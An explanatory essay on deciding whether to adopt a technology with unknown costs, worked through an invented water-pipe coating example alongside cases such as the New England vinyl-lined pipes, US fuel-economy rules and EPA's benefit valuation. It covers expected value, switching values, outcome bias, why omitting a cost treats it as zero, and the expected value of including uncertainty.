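# Adopting a technology whose costs are not yet known: ignored uncertainty and the value of waiting

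## Adopting, waiting or refusing: the parts of the decision

Adopting a technology means committing resources to it, usually before anyone knows all of its consequences. An unknown cost is a possible harm or expense whose size, probability or even existence nobody has established at the time of the decision. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain, offers general methods for dealing with such costs. Economists who study irreversible investment have worked on when to invest, and researchers in health technology assessment (the evaluation of drugs and devices before a health system pays for them) have applied both approaches to medicine. In all three fields, the decision maker can adopt now, wait for more information, or refuse.

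In an invented example, a city can coat the inside of its water pipes, which would save it £10 million a year for two years, this year and next. The pipes are then due for replacement. The city estimates a 0.25 probability that the coating would release something harmful into the water. If it did, the damage would cost £30 million a year.

The city's options are to adopt the coating, wait or refuse it. The city neither knows nor controls whether the coating is harmful. Decision analysts call such possibilities "states of the world". Here there are two, harmful and not harmful, and each has a probability.

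| | Harmless (probability 0.75) | Harmful (probability 0.25) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coat now | 10 + 9 = 19 | −20 − 18 = −38 | 4.75 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so here it is 0.75 × 19 − 0.25 × 38 = 4.75. A quicker way to get the same number is to start with an average year, in which the city gains 10 and loses 0.25 × 30 = 7.5, leaving 2.5. Next year's amounts count at 0.9 of this year's, so two years are worth 1.9 × 2.5 = 4.75. The table has no row for waiting because the value of waiting depends on what the city would learn in the meantime.

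Refusal is worth 0 only because the city measures every option against continuing with bare pipes. The 10 a year that the coating would save already includes the costs of bare pipes. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, calls this baseline "business as usual" and requires officials to keep it on every shortlist.

Adopting the coating breaks even when the expected damage equals the gain. With damage of 30 a year and a gain of 10, this happens when the probability of harm is one third, so the city needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the coating is safe. The Treasury calls this break-even probability a switching value, and the other inputs have switching values too. At a probability of 0.25, coating stops being worthwhile if the damage reaches 40 a year instead of 30, or if the gain turns out to be 7.5 instead of 10. The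 margin on the gain is uncomfortably small because appraisals tend to overstate benefits and understate costs, according to the Treasury, which tells officials to correct for this explicitly.

### Time, irreversibility and the limits of an average

The factor of 0.9 is a discount, which gives later sums less weight because people generally prefer to have benefits sooner and bear costs later. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) defines the present value of a net benefit expected in year t as that benefit divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. A factor of 0.9 corresponds to a steep rate of about 11%. After the review, the British government lowered its standard rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). At 3%, the coating would be worth 4.93 instead of 4.75.

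So the discount rate hardly matters to the city, and it has no effect on the break-even probability, because the gain and the damage fall in the same years. It matters much more for a harm that takes decades to appear. A cost of 30 that arrives after thirty years counts as 10.7 today at a rate of 3.5% and as 12.4 at 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the city cannot remove the coating. Here, a decision counts as irreversible if undoing it is impossible or, more commonly, too expensive. If the city could notice the harm after a year and strip the pipes for free, it would lose 20 from a harmful coating instead of 38.

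In the late 1960s an American manufacturer began lining asbestos cement water pipes with vinyl to cure complaints about taste and smell. Workers dissolved the vinyl in a solvent, tetrachloroethylene, painted it on, dried the pipes for 48 hours and shipped them. The manufacturer assumed that most of the solvent would evaporate before installation. In 1980 officials in New England found it leaching into drinking water (Aschengrau, Weinberg and colleagues, 2009, *Prenatal exposure to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the risk of congenital anomalies*). In one Cape Cod town, water in pipes along dead-end streets contained 1,600 to 7,750 micrograms of the solvent per litre; the present federal limit is 5. By then Massachusetts and Rhode Island, the two affected states, had about 750 miles of the pipe in about 100 cities and towns, according to the later paper *Modeled exposure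 to tetrachloroethylene-contaminated drinking water and the occurrence of birth defects*. Replacing the pipe cost too much, so officials flushed the worst stretches.

Even the size of the harm stayed uncertain for decades. Aschengrau and colleagues compared 1,658 children whose mothers had drunk the contaminated water with 2,999 whose mothers had not. In the most exposed quarter, the odds of a birth defect were 1.5 times those of the unexposed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 2.5, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. The researchers relied on mothers' own reports and had few cases.

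One reasonable objection to judging the coating by its average alone is that coating gives the city one chance in four of losing 38, and many people would not swap a certain 4.75 for that gamble. Economists account for this with the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a decision maker would accept in place of the gamble. For someone who dislikes risk, it is usually lower than the expected value, but it can also be higher. In an example from the OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a farmer can buy flood defences that bring in 350 pounds if a flood comes (probability 0.2) and lose 100 if it doesn't, an expected loss of 10. A sufficiently cautious farmer would still find them worth buying, because they pay out when the farmer's income is low.

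A city can spread a financial loss over many taxpayers, which weakens the case for a correction, but spreading does less to help the households that fall ill. The pipe-coating example leaves this out and assumes the city cares only about the average.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

If the 0.25 comes from records of several hundred similar coatings, a quarter of which proved harmful, the city faces risk, meaning that it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If chemists agree that the coating could leach but nobody has grounds for a figure, the city faces ambiguity, meaning that it knows the outcomes but not their probabilities. If the coating does some damage that nobody has thought of, the city is in ignorance, and its table has no column for that damage.

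In *Grappling with Ignorance*, Roy and Zeckhauser (2015) use "uncertainty" for what other economists call ambiguity, and hold that probabilities are unknown in virtually all real-life decisions. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from historical cases of hazards, uses the word in the same way. Its first lesson is that people appraising technologies should respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk.

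The European Environment Agency also gives a real technology as an example of each situation, with dates. Asbestos has been a case of risk since 1965, because its dust causes respiratory disease, lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs) with known probabilities. Antibiotics in animal feed have been a case of ambiguity since 1969, because scientists knew that the practice might produce resistant bacteria that infect people but could not say how likely this was. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were a case of ignorance until 1974, when chemists worked out that they could destroy the ozone layer. A refrigerator maker who assessed toxicity and fire risk in 1950 would have found the gases excellent on both counts, and studying those two hazards more carefully would not have revealed the danger to the ozone layer.

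The dates matter because they mark what was known at the time, and the chemistry of the gases was the same in 1973 as in 1975. They also show why it helps to separate two kinds of ignorance, as Roy and Zeckhauser do. In primary ignorance, a decision maker doesn't realise that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. In recognised ignorance, the decision maker knows that important outcomes may be missing, but not which ones. Somebody who made the effort could think of some of the missing outcomes, but nobody could have thought of the others.

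The manufacturer of New England's lined pipes knew that the solvent was in the lining and that some might remain, so anyone drawing up the table could have included the hazard. The mistake was an assumption about a known hazard, which makes this case different from that of the ozone layer.

Ambiguity about the probability of harm doesn't always prevent a decision, because the city only needs to know whether that probability is above or below one third. If the experts' estimates run from 0.05 to 0.2, the city can coat its pipes even though the experts disagree. If the estimates run from 0.1 to 0.6, the choice depends on which estimates are right, so the city needs either better evidence or a rule for choosing without probabilities.

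### Doubts about the technology and doubts about what comes next

So far the city's doubts have been about whether the coating works and whether it does harm. A buyer can also be unsure what the technology will cost next year, or whether a better version will replace it. The two kinds of doubt often occur together, and it is easy to merge them into a vague feeling that it is too early to buy.

If the city knows for certain that the coating is harmless, coating now is worth 19. But suppose the city can coat its pipes only once, and an improved product due next year would save 22 a year instead of 10. Waiting for it is worth 0.9 × 22 = 19.8, slightly more than coating now. Waiting can therefore be better even when the city knows next year's product and price exactly.

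HM Treasury notes that computers have become cheaper relative to other goods and land more expensive, and that mobile phones have risen in price partly because they do more. Appraisers therefore need to consider whether each price will follow general inflation.

The two doubts differ in how they can be settled. If somebody pays for it, a laboratory can soak a length of coated pipe this year and measure what comes out. Testing today's coating will reveal little about next year's rival product, though. For that, the city can look for announcements and price trends, but otherwise it has to wait.

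### What counts as waiting

Waiting means leaving the pipes uncoated for now and deciding later. In the first year it looks the same as refusal, but refusal is final, while a city that waits can still coat the pipes the next year and intends to decide again.

If the city waits, it gives up an expected gain of 2.5 in the first year, or a gain of 10 if the coating is harmless. It avoids a first-year loss of 20 if the coating is harmful, and it may know more when it next decides. The value of waiting, which can be negative, is the expected value of deferring and then choosing well, minus the expected value of adopting now.

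Nobody can wait indefinitely, either. *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), the National Academies' guide for leaders of American public agencies, advises counting inaction among the risks, because not acting eventually becomes a decision by default and delay can close off options. The city's option to wait lasts one year. If it leaves the pipes bare in the second year as well, it has refused. An organisation that defers without setting a date or saying what evidence would change its mind may end up refusing in the same way, without having considered whether to refuse.

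The city could also coat one district first and wait on the rest. The National Academies advise leaders to split a decision across time and places when uncertainty is high. A pilot would commit only part of the money and expose only some of the residents, but for those residents the coating would be as irreversible as a citywide one.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

If a hundred cities each coated their pipes with a different product, and the figures in the table applied to all of them, on average 75 would gain 19 and 25 would lose 38. All hundred would have made the same decision on the same information, so the 75 would deserve no more credit for their judgement than the 25. If a city believes the probability of harm is one half, the expected value of coating is 1.9 × (10 − 15) = −9.5. Coating would then be a poor decision even if the city came out 19 ahead, as it would half the time.

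Baron and Hershey (1988) state in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the quality of that decision. They also showed that people find this principle hard to apply. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician recommends a heart operation that 8% of patients do not survive. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although they knew the odds in both versions. Across all matched pairs of cases, they rated the successful version higher in 44% and the failed version higher in 9%.

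The sample was small, at twenty students, but each saw both versions, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would shrink the effect. Four further studies found the same tendency, including among participants who said outcomes should not count.

The error does harm after successes as well as failures. A writer in Amstat News (2026), a magazine for statisticians, argues that successes should be audited as closely as failures, because a lucky result encourages people to repeat the poor process behind it.

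Outcomes are still useful as evidence. Baron and Hershey compare drawing cards from a pack. If the pack is ordinary and each card is put back, a red card teaches nothing about the proportion of red cards, which is already known. If the make-up of the pack is unknown, every draw is informative. In the same way, one harmful coating should barely change a well-founded estimate of 0.25, but it should change an estimate that was little better than a guess. The harm gives the next city a reason to revise its estimate, but it is no reason to judge the first city's choice differently.

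Even when a decision is judged by what was known at the time, the decision-maker can be criticized for not finding out more. The manufacturer of the lined pipes could probably have checked its assumption by measuring the solvent left in a few dried lengths before shipping them. This criticism depends on what the manufacturer knew in the late 1960s and how little the check would have cost, so it would be just as sound if all the solvent had evaporated.

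## Why leaving an unknown cost out treats it as zero

Suppose the city's engineers know that the coating would save £10 million a year. Chemists have warned them that it could release something harmful, but nobody will put a number on the harm, so the engineers leave it out and report that coating is worth £19 million. If they had counted the harm at its expected size, £7.5 million a year, they would have reported £4.75 million.

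Leaving an unknown cost out of the total altogether is an omission. Critics often say that omission values the cost at zero, and their argument has four steps:

1. The decision maker ranks the options by a total.
2. A missing item adds nothing to that total.
3. The plausible values of the missing item do not average zero.
4. So the decision maker ranks the options as someone certain that the cost is zero would rank them.

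Let K be the net value of everything the city can count and U the unknown cost. The expected value of coating is K − E[U], where E[U] is the expected value of U. Leaving U out gives K, which is correct only if E[U] is zero. Since a harm can't be less than zero, E[U] is zero only if the city is certain the coating is harmless. By leaving the harm out, the engineers have given it the lowest value it could take, even if they feel they have stayed neutral.

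If the city's only alternative is to refuse the coating, omitting the harm does not change the decision, because the coating is worth more than 0 whether the harm is left out (19) or counted (4.75). But suppose the city could also buy a cement lining, with a long safety record, that would save 6 a year, or 11.4 over the two years. Engineers who omit the harm would rank the coating first, by 19 to 11.4, while those who count it would rank the cement first, by 11.4 to 4.75. The coating leads the cement by only 4 a year on the known items, so an expected harm above 4 a year reverses the order.

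### Carbon in American fuel-economy rules

Judges examined this argument in a dispute over fuel economy standards for American trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the average fuel economy that each manufacturer's new vehicles must reach. In 2006 it issued standards for light trucks, which include many SUVs, minivans and pickups, for model years 2008 to 2011. To set the 2011 standard, its analysts added fuel-saving technology to each manufacturer's fleet until one more improvement would cost as much as its fuel savings and other benefits were worth. Leaving out a benefit under this procedure tends to lower the standard. The analysts left out the benefit of emitting less carbon dioxide because, the agency explained, published estimates of the damage varied too widely.

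Eleven states, Washington DC, New York City and four public interest organisations challenged the rule. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found it arbitrary to leave out a money value for the reduction in carbon and ordered the agency to include one. The agency had argued that placing no value on the reduction was different from valuing it at zero. The judges answered, "We fail to see the difference." They also noted that the agency's lawyer had admitted under questioning that the range of estimates began at $3 per ton of carbon, so zero was below the whole range.

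The agency had put money values on crashes, noise, congestion and energy security, even though those effects were also uncertain, and the judges saw no reason to treat carbon differently.

Leaving out the value of carbon probably changed the result, too. A National Academy of Sciences committee and several commenters had recommended a value of $50 per ton of carbon, or about 15 cents per gallon saved. The Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that counting this could raise the 2011 targets by 0.4 to 1.1 miles per gallon, compared with a total increase of 1.5 from 2008 to 2011. The agency converted the challengers' values to 10 to 22 cents a gallon. It expected the 2011 standard to save 2.8 billion gallons, so the omitted benefit was between $280 million and $616 million before discounting. The agency had estimated the standard's net benefits at $461 million.

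The ruling is narrower than the claim that no value means zero value. The challengers had brought peer-reviewed estimates, and the judges contrasted the challengers with the opponents of a waste incinerator in an earlier case, who had no hard evidence that recycling would reduce the incinerator's pollution. NHTSA had also stated that it set the 2011 standard by monetised net benefits, and it did rank its options by that total. The judges found that its analysis did not account for carbon in either figures or words.

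Federal agencies later used the social cost of carbon, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes as a monetary estimate of the economic impact of emitting one more ton. An opinion article in The Hill credits the 2008 ruling with starting the practice.

US agencies have now largely stopped putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions. In May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told them to stop, even where the law requires them to measure emissions, because the uncertainties "are too great". Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, expected the exceptions to be "few to none". The instruction revoked a Biden-era value of $190 per ton of carbon dioxide (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Clark also noted that no Supreme Court case known to the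 office required agencies to monetise emissions. Agencies facing an appeals court precedent that did require it were to ask the Department of Justice about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow such a precedent in other cases.

Clark lists eight uncertainties, among them future economic growth, future population, technology that may help people adapt, and the discount rate. These are all good reasons for a wide range, but none is a reason to centre the range on zero. The strongest doubt on the list is whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that they are not, and otherwise put the damage at $50 a ton, would still get an average of $25. The average would be zero only if the possible gains from emissions offset the possible damage, and Clark does not argue that they do. The memorandum also directs agencies to count only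 domestic effects wherever the law allows, which would lower the figure but not to zero.

NHTSA followed the policy in its next fuel-economy proposal. Its *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) gave climate effects no dollar value in the primary analysis but did give them one in sensitivity analyses, which rerun the calculation with different assumptions. This is an improvement on 2006, because readers can at least see how the omission affects the results. Like the judges in 2008, the Institute for Energy Research's *Comment on The Safer Affordable Fuel Efficient SAFE Vehicles Rule III* (2026) described the primary analysis as setting the social cost of carbon "to zero", but it strongly supported that choice. The model multiplies tons of emissions by a price, so someone has to enter a price, and the two sides disagree only about whether zero is a sensible one.

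NHTSA's administrator signed the final version, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), on 25 September. Regulators had earlier projected that average fuel economy would reach 50.4 miles per gallon by model year 2031, but under this rule they expect only 34.9, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026). A week later the group that had led the challenge to the 2006 standards announced a coalition's lawsuit against the rule. NHTSA itself estimates that vehicles will burn more than 121 billion extra gallons of fuel by 2050, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026). The carbon in that fuel would do about $18 billion of damage at 15 cents a gallon, and about $250 billion at $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, or roughly $2.10 a gallon. These sums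 are only rough because they ignore discounting and mix the dollars of different years. Clark is right that the range is enormous, but it does not include zero.

### Declining to give a number

In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It made the change in a rule on gas turbines and said it would still estimate the quantities of pollution, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026). Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reports that an EPA spokesperson responded to critics by saying that not monetising a health impact is different from not considering or valuing it.

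The spokesperson is right as a matter of logic. An official can read the total, then read a page about asthma, and choose with both in mind. That official isn't ranking the options by the total alone, so leaving asthma out of the total doesn't necessarily treat its cost as zero. The objection fits EPA better than it would have fitted NHTSA in 2006, because the law often prevents EPA from basing a decision on costs and benefits. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, acknowledges this.

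But the official still has to choose. If the city picks the coating over the cement, it acts as though the expected harm were below 4 a year, and if it picks the cement, as though the harm were above 4. For anyone who cares about averages, these are the only possibilities apart from an exact tie, even if the city never thinks about the number. So declining to give a number commits the city to treating the harm as above or below 4 without having considered that threshold, but it doesn't commit the city to zero.

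Leaving a cost out can also lead people to overestimate it. *Don't take zero for an answer* (Weidema, 2016), a blog post about assessing products' environmental effects, describes an economist who wanted to discuss the electromagnetic fields around power lines only in words, because knowledge of their effects was too uncertain. Weidema expects decision makers to ignore such a warning. He thinks the result may be worse if they don't, because people with an interest in the matter can use the lack of a figure to present the effect as important when a simple worst-case figure would have shown that it can't be.

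It is hard to know how much a harm described only in words counts beside a cost given in dollars. For the turbine rule, EPA put industry's costs at about $22.6 million a year and gave no dollar figure for health, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary cost of air pollution's health impacts dropped from EPA assessments*. Anyone who wants to compare the two has to put their own dollar value on the pollution. EPA had provided a value two years earlier, in 2024, when it tightened the standard for fine particles and announced health benefits of up to $77 for every dollar spent.

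EPA stopped on the grounds that such estimates gave the public a false sense of precision. That is a fair criticism of a single number with no range, but Resources for the Future replies that EPA had also published confidence bounds and sensitivity analyses for decades. It also argues that the agency is selective about precision. EPA's analysis of the turbine rule spends six lines on the uncertainty in industry's costs but still reports those costs. Leaving out every uncertain item on both sides would make the total incomplete and possibly useless, but wouldn't bias it in a predictable direction. Leaving out only the uncertain benefits biases the total against regulation.

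According to Scienceline's *Trump's EPA to ignore economic benefits of clean air* (2026), EPA also pointed out that the Biden administration had not put a money value on many air pollutants and that nobody had objected. Every appraisal leaves something out, but that doesn't make any particular omission harmless. Fine particles are a poor choice to omit because they account for most of the measured benefits of federal regulation.

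Other people decline to give a number because pricing deaths seems wrong. Economists who do price them use the value of a statistical life. In an example from Resources for the Future, people will pay an average of $10 each to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 people will together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. The figure measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not what a person is worth. A reader may still dislike this method, but a city deciding whether to spend an extra £4 million a year to avoid a health risk has to weigh money against health anyway.

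### Omitted benefits and the faults of the old pipes

Appraisers leave out benefits as well. Suppose the coating also has a 0.25 chance of cutting leaks enough to gain the city an extra 30 a year. The expected gain of 7.5 exactly cancels the expected harm, so the average value of coating returns to 19, the figure the engineers got by leaving out both effects.

Omitting two items that happen to cancel gives the right total only by luck, because nobody can tell that they cancel without some idea of the size of each. In the light-truck case, NHTSA argued that if it had counted carbon emissions, it would also have had to count the extra deaths from making vehicles lighter, and that the two would have balanced out. The Ninth Circuit found no evidence for this and noted that the safety effect itself was controversial.

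The harm and the extra gain also cancel only on average. If they are independent, the city has a probability of 0.1875, nearly one in five, of suffering the harm without the gain and losing 38, so its position is very different from having a certain 19.

A more serious objection is that the old technology has unknown costs of its own. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the bare pipes already release something that does 40 a year in damage, and that any lining would stop it. The expected damage is 4 a year, and preventing it raises the value of the coating to 1.9 × (10 − 7.5 + 4) = 12.35. Refusal is still worth 0, because a cost of the bare pipes is counted as a benefit of replacing them. Listing only the worries about the new product therefore biases an appraisal towards refusal, just as leaving them out biases it towards adoption.

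The cement lining gains the same 4 a year, so its lead over the coating doesn't change. An unknown that affects two options equally cancels out in the comparison, so the city only has to estimate the unknowns that differ.

A long record is evidence about an old technology, because faults sometimes show up over time, but it can still miss some. In 1980, for example, New England's vinyl-lined pipes were the old technology, and they were doing harm every day that no one had measured.

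### When an unknown costs nothing

Uncertainty is not a cost in itself, though people who warn against leaving out unknown costs sometimes treat it as one. RTI Health Solutions, a consultancy, calls it a fallacy to think that a risk-neutral decision maker, one who cares only about averages, can ignore uncertainty, and warns that doing so typically leads to high-risk, poor-quality choices. This can happen, but not simply because something is uncertain.

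Suppose the coating has a side effect that is equally likely to save the city another 20 a year or to cost it 20. Coating is then worth either 57 or −19 over the two years, which averages to 19, the same value the city gets by leaving the side effect out. If the city cares only about averages and has to decide today, it is therefore correct to leave the side effect out.

The unknown becomes costly when that description changes, most often because the average isn't zero, as with any effect that can only do harm. A city that dislikes risk would also value an even chance of 57 and −19 at less than 19, the average of the two.

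A cost is easier to miss when it comes from unequal losses above and below the average. Suppose the coating leaves some solvent behind, and the amount is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the rated level. A unit too much does damage worth 12 a year, while a unit too little brings no benefit, so the expected cost is 6 a year. An engineer who uses the average amount, which is the rated level, will calculate no cost. This is best-estimate substitution, which means deciding as if an uncertain quantity were certain to equal its average. It can give the wrong answer even when the average is exactly right.

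Finally, a city that counts the side effect as zero loses a chance to learn, because it sees no reason to test for it. If a laboratory could find out beforehand which way the side effect goes, the city would coat its pipes only in the good case. It would gain 57 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 28.5 instead of 19.

### Filling the blank

Missing data can easily be counted as zero in life-cycle assessment, the method that adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. The total covers many processes, and some suppliers have no emissions data or won't share it. Suppose that making the city's coating takes five steps that emit 2 tons each, for a total of 10. A rival product also takes five steps. Four of them emit 2.2 tons each, and the supplier of the fifth gives no figure. A spreadsheet that skips the blank gives the rival a total of 8.8 tons,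 which makes it look cleaner. If the analyst fills the blank with the average of the rival's other steps, the total is 11 tons.

The rival scores better because its supplier measured less. Omission therefore biases the comparison and gives a company less incentive to find out what its product does. Weidema argues that analysts should not use high uncertainty as a reason to exclude an effect, and that they should teach their clients to ask for completeness and for the uncertainty in each figure.

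Filling the blank with a typical value gives a provisional estimate, and the city can do the same for its coating. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) recommends expert judgement when data are sparse. If the city asks three chemists for the probability of harm and they answer 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45, the average is 0.25, which again gives an expected harm of 7.5 a year and a value of 4.75. This estimate deserves little confidence, but it is a better guess than zero, which none of the chemists gave.

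A range shows how uncertain the estimate is. If the yearly damage could be anywhere from 20 to 40 and its probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.45, the expected yearly harm runs from 0.1 × 20 = 2 to 0.45 × 40 = 18, and coating is worth anywhere from 15.2 to −15.2. Even the highest value is below the 19 that the engineers first reported. The range includes values above and below both alternatives, so it doesn't settle what the city should do, but it shows that the unknown cost could change the decision.

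One worry about provisional estimates is that whoever picks the number can determine the decision. This is part of the case against the social cost of carbon, which the executive order behind Clark's memorandum calls politicised. Break-even analysis partly avoids this problem. The appraiser reports the unknown's switching value instead of estimating the unknown, and readers judge whether the unknown could plausibly be that large. For the city, expected harm must reach 10 a year for refusal to beat the coating, and 4 a year for the cement to beat it. Dividing each threshold by the probability of harm gives the damage needed.

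| Probability of harm | Yearly damage at which refusal draws level with coating | Yearly damage at which cement draws level with coating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 16 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 8 |

If the damage is 30 a year, the most optimistic chemist, who puts the probability of harm at 0.1, would choose the coating over the cement, and the other two would choose the cement. Only the chemist at 0.45 would prefer bare pipes to the coating. That disagreement would matter if the cement were unavailable. Since it is available, the city needs to know whether the probability of harm is above or below 4/30, or about 0.13, and it can ask the chemists that directly.

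Break-even analysis also shows when an omission is harmless. Suppose the coating might wear out some valves, at a cost of at most 1 a year. The coating beats refusal by 2.5 a year and already loses to the cement, so no plausible figure for the valves changes the ranking, and the engineers can leave them out with a note saying why. The Institute of Medicine likewise advises analysts against spending extensive resources on an uncertainty that has little bearing on the decision. It adds that decision makers need to know about any default assumptions in an assessment. A blank treated as zero in a spreadsheet is one such assumption. In 2006 NHTSA asserted that no compelling evidence showed its unmonetised benefits would change the 2011 standard. This was a claim about break-even, but the agency left the calculation to commenters.

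The economist David Pannell sets out the method's limits in a reply to a reader of Pannell Discussions' *BCA criticisms 2*. The method usually changes one input at a time and ignores how probable each value is, so the appraiser must also judge how far each input could realistically move. Pannell prefers Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain inputs and reports the spread of results. But that needs a probability distribution for every input, which the city does not have for its coating.

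Changing one input at a time can also hide the combined effect of several small omissions. Three costs like that of the valves, each up to £1 million a year and too small to change the decision alone, could together exceed the coating's margin of £2.5 million a year over refusal. That margin also has to cover costs nobody has thought of. The city can't estimate those, but it can ask whether the margin is a comfortable allowance for them, and it should also ask how large an allowance the bare pipes need.

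## What ignoring uncertainty costs and what resolving it is worth

Engineers who enter the coating's harm as £7.5 million a year are simplifying it, because the harm will be either £30 million a year or nothing. Entering the average as if it were certain is called best-estimate substitution. Analysts do it all the time, and it can cost anything from nothing to a great deal.

Max Henrion, a decision analyst, proposed a way to measure the cost in a 1982 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Morgan and Henrion (2012), in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, a chapter that first appeared in their 1990 book on uncertainty, present decision analysis as a practical use for Socrates' view that wisdom means knowing how little one knows. Henrion's measure is the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU):

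EVIU = E[v(d\*, X)] − E[v(d₀, X)]

Here X is the uncertain quantity, v(d, X) is the worth of option d for a given X, and E is the average over the possible values of X. The option d\* has the highest average worth, and d₀ is the option that would be best if X were exactly its average. EVIU is therefore the difference between the average worth of d\* and that of d₀, so it is zero when even a badly wrong forecast leads to the right choice.

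If the city must either coat its pipes permanently or refuse, EVIU is zero. Coating is worth 1.9 × (10 − H), where H is the yearly harm in millions, and this averages 4.75 million over the two possible values of H. Putting the average harm of 7.5 million into the formula gives the same result because the payoff is linear, falling by 1.9 million for each extra million of harm. Both methods favour coating, so the engineers lose nothing by using the average harm.

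That result depends on which single number they use. The modelling software Analytica has a function for EVIU that, according to the documentation page *Expected value of information*, replaces each uncertain input with its middle value, usually the median. The coating is more likely than not to be harmless, so its median harm and its most likely harm are both zero. An engineer who enters either number leaves out the cost. If the cement lining is also available, this engineer will pick the coating, which is worth 4.75 on average, over the cement, which is worth 11.4. The EVIU is then the difference, 6.65.

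### Payoffs that bend

Even the true average can mislead when payoffs aren't linear. Suppose the coating's manufacturer must decide how large a plant to build. Each unit of capacity costs 7 (in thousands of pounds), and each unit sold earns 10. Demand is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 150 units, so it averages 100. A manager who plans for the average builds 100 units and forecasts a profit of 100 × (10 − 7) = 300.

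| Capacity | Profit if demand is 50 | Profit if demand is 100 | Profit if demand is 150 | Average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 | −200 | 300 | 300 | 133.3 |
| 150 | −550 | −50 | 450 | −50 |

The 100-unit plant earns 133.3 on average, less than half the forecast. A plant half the size would earn 150, so the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) is the difference, 16.7.

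Low demand reduces the plant's profit more than high demand increases it. When demand is 50, half the plant stands idle. When demand is 150, the plant can't make the extra 50 units, so it earns no more than it would at 100. The first 50 units of capacity will certainly sell. Each of the next 50 will sell with probability two thirds, so it earns £6,667 on average and costs £7,000. Building them therefore loses an average of £333 each, or about £16,700 in total.

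If capacity cost 6 instead of 7, the second 50 units would pay for themselves and the manager would be right to build 100. The forecast would still be far too high (400, against a true average of 233.3), but the EVIU would be zero. The size of the forecasting error is therefore a poor guide to how much ignoring uncertainty costs.

Chapter 16 of Sam Savage's *The Flaw of Averages* describes a similar case about a microchip maker. The underlying point is Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a nonlinear function is generally not the function of the average. Planning on averages makes the forecast too high where a payoff curve flattens out, as the plant's does, and too low where the curve bends upward. For example, if the city could strip a harmful coating for free after one year, it would lose 20 instead of 38, and coating would be worth 0.75 × 19 − 0.25 × 20 = 9.25. An engineer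 who treats the harm as a known 7.5 sees no reason to strip the pipes and calculates a value of 4.75.

Catching a plane is a standard example, and Analytica includes a version of it. The drive to the airport takes about 60 minutes, the walk from the car to the gate takes 10, and the airline wants passengers at the gate 30 minutes before departure. Someone who treats these figures as certain leaves 100 minutes before departure and misses roughly half of all flights. If missing a flight is as bad as losing 400 minutes, the average loss under this policy is 313.7 minutes. The best policy is to leave 140 minutes before departure, which reduces the average loss to 151 minutes, so the EVIU is about 163 minutes per trip.

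### The cost in real plans

Operations researchers, who build mathematical models for planning, usually call the same quantity the value of the stochastic solution. *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems* (2020) calls it the "expected cost of ignoring uncertainty" and traces it to work by Birge in 1982, the year of Henrion's thesis.

In *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience*, Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues (2026) worked out which of Texas's 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes should get floodwalls. They took 27 past tropical cyclones, raised the rainfall to match climate projections for 2025 to 2050, and found that 122 facilities would flood in at least one storm. They then compared a plan based on each facility's average flood depth with a plan based on all 27 storms.

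The average-depth plan left expected losses of about $766 million per storm, and a larger budget didn't reduce them. Planning with all the storms cut those losses by $210 million with a budget of $50 million, by $564 million with $300 million, and by $755 million with $600 million. The average-depth plan does worse because averaging understates severe floods. For example, a nursing home that floods to nine feet in one storm and stays dry in the other 26 has an average depth of four inches. A planner using that average has no reason to build a high wall, and a low one is nearly useless in the storm that floods the building. The dollar figures are probably too high, since the researchers assumed that no facility has any protection today and that any water over the wall shuts a building completely.

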